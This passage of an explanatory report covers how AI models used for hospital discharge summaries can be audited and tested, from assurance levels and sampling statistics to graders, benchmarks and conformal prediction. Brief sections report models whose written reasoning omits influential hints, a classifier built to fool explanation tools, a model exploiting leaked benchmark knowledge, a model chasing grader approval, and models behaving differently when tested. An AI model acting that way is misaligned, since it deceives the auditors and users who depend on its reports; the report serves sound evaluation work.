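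Auditors can also have deep access to a different version of the model from the one the hospital uses. The hospital's version may have its own instructions and filters, and draw on a patient database that the provider's test version lacks. Brundage and colleagues warn that even modest changes like these can alter a system's behaviour, and that an audit can be right about the version it examined but misleading about the one in use. They therefore want auditors to see incident reports and records of decisions and interview staff, as well as test the model.

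### Is a model's explanation evidence of how it reached an answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. If the hospital's model wrote "the admission chart lists 50 mg, so I will use that dose", an auditor could not be sure that the dose came from the chart, because the model generated that sentence in the same way as the rest of its text.

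*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so longer reasoning was not more reliable.

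Newer models have replaced both, and their percentages may differ. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR also objected to the broader conclusion. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, so METR used hints too complicated to exploit without working through them. The written reasoning then almost always showed that the model had used the hint. This suggests that written reasoning is better evidence for a long calculation than for a simple step like copying a dose from a chart.

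Explanation tools can be deceived. Two widely used ones, LIME and SHAP, estimate which parts of an input mattered by changing the input and seeing how the output changes. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues built a classifier that used race to make decisions about real people's records but behaved harmlessly on the artificial inputs these tools create. Both tools produced innocent-looking explanations for it. Few providers would do this, but an auditor who suspects deception cannot rely on these tools alone.

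Changing the evidence and rerunning the model is a more direct test. The auditor could remove the 50 mg entry from the admission chart and regenerate the draft several times. If the dose disappears or changes every time, the model was almost certainly relying on that entry. This test requires only black-box access, but its result applies only to that draft.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The levels are for audits of the safety and security of frontier developers and their models. Frontier developers are companies whose models are no more than a year behind the most advanced.

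| Level | Duration | Main access | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; a little non-public information | Achievable already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Grey-box access; internal safety documents; samples of training and test logs; staff interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
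| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any area | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon. AAL-2 also depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets.

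At AAL-1, an auditor might report that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Auditors at this level rely largely on what the company tells them. They could miss abilities that only sophisticated testing would reveal, gaps between written policy and actual practice, and anything the company deliberately hid.

At AAL-2, auditors might report that they reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. They could catch carelessness or cherry-picked results. But they examine only a sample of systems and processes, so they could miss problems outside that sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud.

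An AAL-3 auditor could state, based on continuous monitoring and an account of how the company used its computing power, that the company had done no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. That statement could still be wrong if someone had tampered with the monitoring equipment or the hardware, or if several parties had colluded. AAL-4 is meant to detect even that kind of deception. Auditors might use cryptographic logs and checks built into the hardware to confirm that a company had kept to agreed limits on training models for dangerous tasks. They could still miss an entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography, and Brundage and colleagues say that no form of verification gives an absolute guarantee.

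The levels measure how hard it would be for an audit's conclusion to be wrong, including through deception. Like limited and reasonable assurance, they do not measure how well the system performs.

Cost also limits who can use the higher levels. The rough estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for the levels above. Few hospitals could commission such an audit, though a regulator or a large group of buyers might. Several people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that test or certify AI and could gain business from it, but the proposal states openly what each level would miss.

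### Objections to deep access, and the proposed answers

Companies have serious reasons to refuse white-box access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each additional auditor with access could leak them. Privacy law may restrict who can see the training data, and export controls may exclude foreign auditors. An auditor who works for several competitors could also carry ideas from one to another. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off for a company's own auditors, whose access to technical information improves assurance but increases the security risk. Using in-house staff reduces the exposure but raises more doubts about independence.

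The usual precaution is to control how auditors handle the material. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, with different people examining different parts. They compare this to mergers, in which small "clean teams" study a competitor's secrets in closed environments and take no part in decisions that could exploit those secrets. Gomez and colleagues also consider tiered access and limits on its duration and rate. The hospital would need similar precautions for its own data, because an auditor who compares drafts with notes has to read patients' records.

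Auditors also need to keep their tests secret, because a company that sees the tests can prepare its model for the next round. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer chip, could let auditors test a model without seeing its weights and without the company seeing the tests. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

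These precautions weaken the case for refusing all deep access, but they do not oblige a company to grant it. If a company withholds something from an auditor without adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to infer that it is unfavourable, as financial auditors do, and an independent arbitrator to settle disputes. They would also let companies publish summarised or redacted reports, while boards and some regulators received the full versions. A hospital would normally see only the public version and would have to trust the auditor about the evidence left out.

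## How much can testing tell us about how often a system errs?

The hospital can estimate its model's error rate without an auditor. Its own doctors can check a sample of drafts against the notes and count the material errors. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many drafts they check, how they choose them and how reliably they spot mistakes.

### When the sample contains no errors

Suppose the doctors check 50 of October's drafts and find no errors. If the model errs in 2% of drafts, each draft has a 98% chance of being fine, and the chance that all 50 are fine is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A model that produces 200 bad drafts a month would pass this test more than a third of the time.

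Statisticians use the same reasoning to find the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For 50 clean drafts, the bound is 5.8%. A tester who wants a bound of p needs ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) clean cases, rounded up.

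| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Cases needed, all without error |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 2% or more | 149 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 |

The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases. To show that fewer than one draft in 10,000 is wrong, the hospital would have to check every draft from a three-month period and find no errors.

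Good models often fail such tests. A model that errs in 0.5% of drafts is well within a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of producing 299 drafts without an error. Allowing one error raises the required sample to 473 drafts.

The tester has to choose between these plans in advance. Someone who plans for 299 drafts, finds one error and then continues to 473 has given the model two chances to pass. A model that errs in exactly 1% of drafts would pass about 7.6% of the time under that procedure, so the confidence is about 92%, not 95%. Repeating the whole test is worse, because a provider that draws 14 separate samples of 149 drafts from a model with a 2% error rate has about an even chance of getting at least one clean sample to show customers.

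### When the sample contains 20 errors

If the doctors check 1,000 drafts and find 20 material errors, their best estimate of the error rate is 2%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. A sample of 1,000 would contain 20 or more errors only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 1.2%, and 20 or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 3.1%. In a month of 10,000 drafts, that range corresponds to about 120 to 310 drafts with material errors.

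If the hospital's contract set a limit of 3%, this result would not show that the provider had met it, even though the estimate of 2% is below the limit. A larger sample might show that, but halving the width of the interval requires checking roughly four times as many drafts. With 80 errors in 4,000 drafts, the estimate would still be 2%, but the interval would narrow to about 1.6% to 2.5%.

The 95% means that if testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Unlike an accountant's "reasonable assurance", this confidence level is a number, but it accounts only for chance differences between samples, not for a badly chosen sample, a change to the model or mistakes by the people who grade the drafts.

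### Choosing the cases

The calculation treats errors in different drafts as independent, but in practice they cluster. If one ward's template contains an outdated dose, the model may copy it into every draft for that ward. Suppose the 1,000 drafts come in 100 groups of ten, and errors within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The usual adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8, which leaves the equivalent of about 360 independent drafts. The interval around 2% then widens to about 0.8% to 4%.

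Researchers face the same problem when they draw many comparisons from a few documents. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of papers in the Nature family of journals, compared 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers, but the pairs came from 82 papers. The researchers therefore calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers. Treating the pairs as independent would probably have made the results look much more precise than they were.

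The test cases also need to match the mix of cases the system will handle in use. In the earlier example, the model erred in 1% of drafts for simple stays and 11% for complicated ones. At a specialist hospital where half the patients had complicated stays, its error rate would be 6%, even if the provider had accurately measured a 2% rate in its own tests.

Even a representative sample can miss a high error rate in a small group of patients. Suppose 100 of the month's 10,000 patients are on dialysis and the model gets 20% of their drafts wrong, perhaps because it mishandles doses for people with kidney failure. Those 20 errors, plus 180 among the other 9,900 patients, make an overall error rate of 2%. A random sample of 1,000 drafts would include about ten for dialysis patients, and there is an 11% chance that all ten would be correct. If two of the ten were wrong, the exact interval for dialysis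 patients would run from 2.5% to 56%, too wide to be much use to a kidney specialist.

To fix this, the doctors could sample the group separately, checking all 100 dialysis drafts and weighting the results by the group's real share of patients when they calculate the overall rate. But they would first have to suspect a problem in that group, and nobody can test every combination of age, illness, language and ward. Showing that the error rate for dialysis patients is below 1% would also take 299 drafts without an error, or three months' worth.

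A model's accuracy on one set of patients may not carry over to another. A well-known example is a model sold by Epic, a large American maker of hospital record software, that scored patients' risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They found an area under the curve of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so a coin toss would get 0.5.

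At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. This was an older kind of risk model, not a language model, and the figures come from one hospital system. But hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model, and a buyer who relied on the developer's figure could have discovered results like Michigan's only by testing the model on local patients.

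Finally, a measured error rate applies only to the version tested. An audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when they no longer apply. For the hospital, the conditions might be version 4.2 of the model, the current instructions and the current mix of wards.

### Automatic graders and how to correct their mistakes

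Every error count depends on the judgment of the people grading the sample. If the doctors who grade it overlook one material error in five, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.6%. A larger sample would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong rate. Having two doctors grade each draft independently would help, but it doubles the grading time, and one doctor already needs about 167 hours to check 1,000 drafts at ten minutes each.

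Developers therefore often use a second language model as the grader, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge". The grader can check all 10,000 drafts quickly, but it makes mistakes. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong drafts it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct drafts it passes.

Suppose the hospital's grader has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. It flags 160 of the 200 wrong drafts and misses 40. It also flags 3% of the 9,800 correct drafts, or 294. It therefore flags 454 of the 10,000 drafts, or 4.54%, which is more than twice the true error rate of 2%. Almost two-thirds of the flagged drafts are correct.

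Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work back to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the equation for what the grader reports. In the hospital's terms, it is:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

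With the hospital's figures, the corrected estimate is (0.0454 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0154 / 0.77 = 0.02, or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to automatic graders and adds a confidence interval.

People can only estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, by grading some drafts themselves and comparing their verdicts with the grader's. When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 0.96 instead of 0.97, the same 4.54% flag rate would imply a true error rate of 0.7%. At 0.98, the true rate would be 3.3%. At 0.95, the formula gives a negative error rate, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

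Suppose doctors check 1,000 correct drafts and find that the grader wrongly flagged 30 of them. The estimated specificity is 0.97, but its exact interval runs from about 0.957 to 0.980. That uncertainty alone allows a true error rate from about 0.4% to 3.3%. In this example, the hospital would have done better to ignore the grader and have doctors grade 1,000 random drafts and count the errors directly, which would have given a narrower interval of 1.2% to 3.1%.

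A grader with low sensitivity and specificity makes the correction still less stable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) traces this to the correction's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1. When the denominator is 0.77, dividing by it enlarges an error in the numerator by about 30%. With a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.6, the denominator is 0.1 and the error grows tenfold. If the grader flags drafts at random, the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

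*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method called PPI++, which uses the grader to adjust the human count. Suppose doctors find errors in 2.3% of 1,000 random drafts. The grader flags 5.0% of those same drafts but only 4.54% of the full month's, which suggests that the sample had a slightly higher share of bad drafts than the month as a whole. PPI++ multiplies the difference by a weight chosen to make the estimate as stable as possible. With a weight of 0.3, the estimate becomes 2.3 + 0.3 × (4.54 − 5.0), or about 2.2%. The doctors still have to grade the first 1,000 drafts, but with a grader as good as the hospital's, PPI++ improves precision about as much as having them check roughly 300 more.

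One advantage of the older correction is that a tester can measure the grader once and reuse the result for other models, but this works only if the grader judges all of them equally well. Suppose the provider measures the grader on one version's drafts and then releases a new version whose errors are harder to spot, so that sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.50. If both versions err in 2% of drafts, the grader will flag 3.94% of the new version's drafts, and the correction with the old figures will give an estimated error rate of 1.2%, leading the provider to report an improvement that had not happened.

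Even within a single project, the grader may be more accurate on some cases than on others. In the study of journal reviews, people labelled 164 pairs to measure how well GPT-5.4 could tell whether two items were similar. Its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The specificity was calculated from three mistakes in 94 pairs, so the exact confidence interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.99. The researchers included this uncertainty in their results, but they had to assume the same accuracy for all 65,704 pairs, which they list as a limitation.

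In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, an automatic grader would overrate the model, which is another reason to measure the grader again for each new model.

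### SWE-bench Verified: leaked problems and a faulty answer key

Benchmarks are fixed sets of test problems that developers use to compare models. They make testing easier because nobody has to write new problems or grade the answers by hand. But if the answer key is wrong or was in the model's training data, a precise score can be badly misleading.

Both happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each problem comes from a real bug in open-source software. The model receives the code and a description of the bug, and it passes if its fix gets through a set of automatic tests. Before release, three software engineers reviewed each problem to remove unfair ones.

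OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that this had not been enough. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected fixes that worked. One required a function named get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentioned.

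The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. Because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, the audit was well suited to finding correct answers that the tests rejected. It was much less likely to find wrong answers that the tests accepted, since those would mostly be among the problems the model seemed to have solved.

Some of the problems had also leaked into training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs of this, and all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the problem text for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case its written reasoning used knowledge of a later release of the software to guess what the hidden tests would require.

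Overly strict tests lower a model's score and leaked answers raise it, and nobody can tell from the score how much the two effects cancel out. Testing on more problems of the same kind would not have fixed this. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation, after estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. The measured error rate depended on who checked the benchmark. Software engineers found 249 broken tasks out of 731, while AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200. This time OpenAI also looked for tests that were too lenient, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

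The hospital's provider could have the same problem if it tested its model on published discharge summaries, because the model's training data may have included them. The hospital's own notes from October are a safer test if nobody has used them to train the model.

### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

A score also depends on the software that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of simple interactive games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the foundation's standard setup.

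The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses the developer's memory features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can continue from earlier work.

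The effect was just as large for the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. Under the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting and reached 99.9%. A score quoted for GPT-6 Astra without the setup is therefore hard to interpret, since it could be as low as 17.5% or as high as 99.9%.

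The setup can change which model comes first. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, by 100% to 97.72%, but according to Faisal, Fable 5.2 leads by 81.2% to 70.3% under the standard setup.

OpenAI had argued for the memory features before either version of Astra came out. OpenAI says in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that it trains its models to keep their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products, so a test that discards the reasoning puts them at a disadvantage. ARC Prize replies that its standard setup gives every developer's model the same interface, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both positions are reasonable, because the standard setup is better for comparing models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter is better for predicting how OpenAI's products will perform. ARC Prize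 now publishes both results with labels.

A hospital that wants to predict how often a model will err should test it inside the software its doctors use. If the provider measured its 2% error rate on full patient records, but the hospital's software cuts records off after 20 pages, that rate does not apply to patients with longer records.

The perfect score is no evidence about discharge summaries either. The formula for clean samples works only when the test cases are a random sample of the cases that matter, and puzzle games are not a sample of discharge summaries. ARC Prize cautions that the games are narrow and closed-ended and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

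Models that recognise a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this possibility as an objection to OpenAI's safety results for GPT-6 Astra.

### What a well-designed test establishes

Most of these problems have practical remedies, and the hospital could run a good test with the staff it has. Before looking at any drafts, the doctors would write down what counts as a material error and how many drafts to check. They would draw 1,000 at random from the log of October's 10,000, all written by version 4.2 in the hospital's own software. They would also check every draft for dialysis patients and other groups they were worried about. Two doctors would grade each draft without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third would settle disagreements. For a random subset, a pharmacist would confirm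 the medicines with the patient, to catch errors that were already in the notes.

If they found 20 errors in the random sample, the hospital could state with 95% confidence that between 1.2% and 3.1% of the drafts that version 4.2 wrote for October's patients contained a material error, as the hospital had defined it in writing. That range doesn't show whether any particular summary is free of material errors, but another hospital could repeat the test and see whether it gets a similar result.

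Such a figure is enough for many decisions. The hospital could hold the provider to a limit, or work out how many errors its doctors need to catch. It could also apply the same definition of an error to letters that doctors wrote without the model. If 4% of those letters contained errors, a model that errs in 2% of its drafts might be worth using despite its 200 bad drafts a month.

Comparing two versions takes more work than measuring one. Suppose the provider announces that version 4.3 has cut the error rate from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, the hospital would need to check about 2,300 drafts from each version. If two doctors each spend ten minutes grading every draft, that takes more than 1,500 hours in total. If the provider releases a new version every month, the hospital will have to accept less certainty or ask the provider to pay for the checking.

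## Can any method guarantee that a particular answer is true?

A doctor signing a discharge summary wants to know whether that summary is right, but a tested error rate of 2% describes only the whole batch. Other methods work on individual answers. A model can decline to answer when it is unsure, or cite its sources. Conformal prediction, a statistical procedure, can replace a single answer with a short list that has a stated chance of including the right one. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof step by step. This comes closest to a guarantee, but it works only for statements written in a formal language.

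### Why language models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucinations to the statistics of training and to how developers score models. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

In the first stage of training, developers fit a model to a huge body of text, so that it gives high probability to the kinds of statements the text contains. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a valid statement with the easier job of recognising one. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are randomly chosen errors. The model takes this test by counting a statement as valid if it gives it more than a certain probability. If the model often fails to separate valid statements from errors, it will also produce errors when it writes:

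err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" test. |V|/|E| is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is tiny for a fact like a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it counts as valid and the share of real text those statements account for. If a model misjudges 10% of the test statements and the last two terms add up to one percentage point, at least 19% of its own statements will be wrong.

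A second result covers arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern that a model could learn. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, but an ordinary person's may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers. Alan Turing used the same quantity to estimate how much a sample has missed: if many things turn up exactly once, many others have probably not turned up at all. A model can only guess at the facts it never saw. With at least 99% probability,

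err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers any question has. Suppose 20% of 100 million birthday examples are singletons and δ is zero. The model will then get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%, because the third term is larger. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier version of this bound, which did not allow for questions or for "I don't know" as an answer.

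The proofs assume that the training text contains no errors and that users' questions resemble those in training. Neither assumption fully holds in practice, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher. The proofs also assume that δ is small, which matters more. Kalai and colleagues justify this by showing that if δ were large, the model could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities, so training should tend to make δ small.

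The bound does not constrain a model that abstains, because the model no longer has this match with the text. If it answers "I don't know" to everything, it never errs, but it puts all its probability on a reply that is rare in real text. δ is then close to 1, so the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database and a calculator could answer a fixed set of questions correctly and decline all others.

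The singleton result concerns facts that a model recalls from training, but the hospital patient's dose is in the notes. If the notes give 25 mg and the draft gives 50 mg, the model has contradicted its own input. Kalai and colleagues give a similar example, in which models miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". They attribute the error mainly to a model poorly suited to the task, since a model that spelled the word out first counted correctly. Such errors should become rarer as models improve, though the theory does not predict when or how quickly.

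The second cause arises later, when developers adjust the model to do well on benchmarks. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with only a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

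"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some target t. A correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. This proves which strategy is best under each scoring rule, but finding out how much of today's hallucination comes from benchmark scoring would take training experiments.

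### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of factual questions that treats abstaining differently from answering wrongly. The original 2025 version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the benchmark, revised it in October by removing questions that were public or had become too easy, correcting faulty ones and adding new ones.

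The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting. Of the questions Astra did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 59% and declined to answer most of the rest.

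Astra's 59% hallucination rate applies only to the questions it fails to answer correctly, not to all its answers. Only Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher accuracy on the same benchmark. The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly depends on both its accuracy and its hallucination rate. A model with 80% accuracy and a 60% hallucination rate answers 12% of questions wrongly, which is 60% of the 20% it fails on. A more cautious model with 40% accuracy and a 30% hallucination rate answers 18% wrongly. Neither rate predicts how often a model will make errors in discharge summaries, because the benchmark's questions are deliberately hard and test what a model can recall, not how well it summarises a document.

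Some scoring has begun to change in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. In Artificial Analysis' main index, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and avoiding hallucination for 5%. A separate Decision Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in November, scores each answer out of 100, giving right answers more than 50 points and wrong answers fewer than 50. Greater confidence raises the score for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one. Several of the index's tests also let the model answer "I don't know".

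### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Developers can measure this by grouping answers by confidence and checking what share of each group is correct. According to Kalai and colleagues, models are often well calibrated after the first stage of training but may become less so in later stages, as GPT-4 did on multiple-choice questions.

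Even perfect calibration only supports a claim about how often answers are wrong. If the hospital's model gave 5,000 doses 99% confidence and was perfectly calibrated, 50 of those doses would be wrong. Calibration alone may not help doctors decide which drafts to check. A model that gave every October draft 98% confidence would be calibrated, because 2% of them contain errors, but the good and bad drafts would all have the same score.

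To be useful, the confidence also has to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Suppose it is, and the model leaves the dose blank in the 500 drafts where its confidence is lowest. Those 500 include 120 of the 200 drafts that would have been bad. The other 9,500 drafts contain the remaining 80, an error rate of about 0.8%. The doctors have to fill in the 500 blanks, and they get no warning about the 80 errors that remain.

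A model's confidence can also depend on irrelevant details of wording. The Decision Index includes a test that asks each of 120 questions in several equivalent forms, with the options reordered or a yes/no question negated, and measures how far the model's probabilities shift. A hospital that relied on a confidence threshold would need to check that similar changes, such as a different order of entries in the notes, did not raise the model's confidence in a wrong dose above the threshold.

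### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction turns a model's unreliable confidence into a promise with a known failure rate. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer (2005) set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. Instead of one answer, the method gives a set of answers, and the promise is

P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the failure rate the user is willing to accept.

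Suppose the hospital has a program that reads handwritten drug charts and gives a probability to each possible dose: 12.5, 25, 50 or 100 mg. The hospital accepts a failure rate of 20%, so α = 0.2.

1. **Calibration set.** A pharmacist establishes the right dose for nine past patients whose charts played no part in training the program.
2. **Score.** For each of these patients, the hospital subtracts the probability the program gave to the right dose from 1. A high score means the program did badly.
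3. **Threshold.** The hospital puts the scores in order and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of patients. Here that is 10 × 0.8, or the eighth.
4. **Set for a new patient.** The set includes every dose whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the nine scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.90. The eighth is 0.55, so the set will include every dose that the program gives a probability of at least 45%. For one new patient, the program gives 97% to 50 mg, so the set contains only that dose. For the patient from bed 12, it gives 48% to 50 mg, 46% to 25 mg and 6% to the other two together. The set therefore contains both 25 and 50 mg, and the doctor knows to find out which is right.

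The promise follows from how the scores are ordered. If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine earlier ones, their score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions among all ten scores. It therefore has an 80% chance of being one of the eight lowest, and in those cases the right dose is in the set. This holds even if the program is inaccurate, but a worse program produces larger sets.

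Stronger promises require more calibration cases. With nine patients and a 5% failure rate, the required score would be the tenth, but there are only nine, so every set would have to include all four doses. A 95% promise requires at least 19 patients, and a 99% promise requires at least 99.

### Why the promise does not cover each patient

The 80% coverage is an average over patients and over possible calibration sets. A hospital has only one calibration set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. With nine calibration patients, there is about a 7% chance that the threshold will be so low that the prediction sets miss the right dose for more than 40% of later patients. With 1,000, the true coverage would usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of 80%.

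Coverage can also differ between groups. Suppose the hospital meets its 90% target overall. The sets could include the right dose for 94% of the 9,000 patients with simple stays but only 54% of the 1,000 with complicated ones. A doctor who relied on the 90% figure when treating patients with complicated stays would then be using sets that omit the right dose almost half the time. The 90% guarantee also doesn't apply separately to sets with a single dose, which doctors are probably least likely to question.

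The hospital can calibrate each group separately, so that the guarantee holds for each group with enough verified cases, but it cannot extend the guarantee to every individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2021) discusses proofs that no method can give such a guarantee for every possible patient without further assumptions, unless its sets are too large to be useful. The method does not show whether the set for the patient from bed 12 contains the right dose.

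The argument about order also fails if new patients differ from old ones. If the hospital adopted a new chart layout that the program often misread, high scores would become more common and coverage might fall from 80% to 60%, although the sets would look the same as before. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the guarantee by giving more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. This works if the hospital knows how the mix of cases has changed and the relation between charts and right doses has stayed the same. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) instead adjusts the threshold after every case, raising it after a miss and lowering it by a smaller amount after a hit. This method keeps the long-run average on target under almost any change, but someone has to keep checking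 what the right answers were.

An answer counts as "right" if it matches what the pharmacist recorded in the calibration set. If the pharmacist copied the doses from the charts without asking the patients, the guarantee covers only agreement with the charts.

### Filtering claims out of generated text

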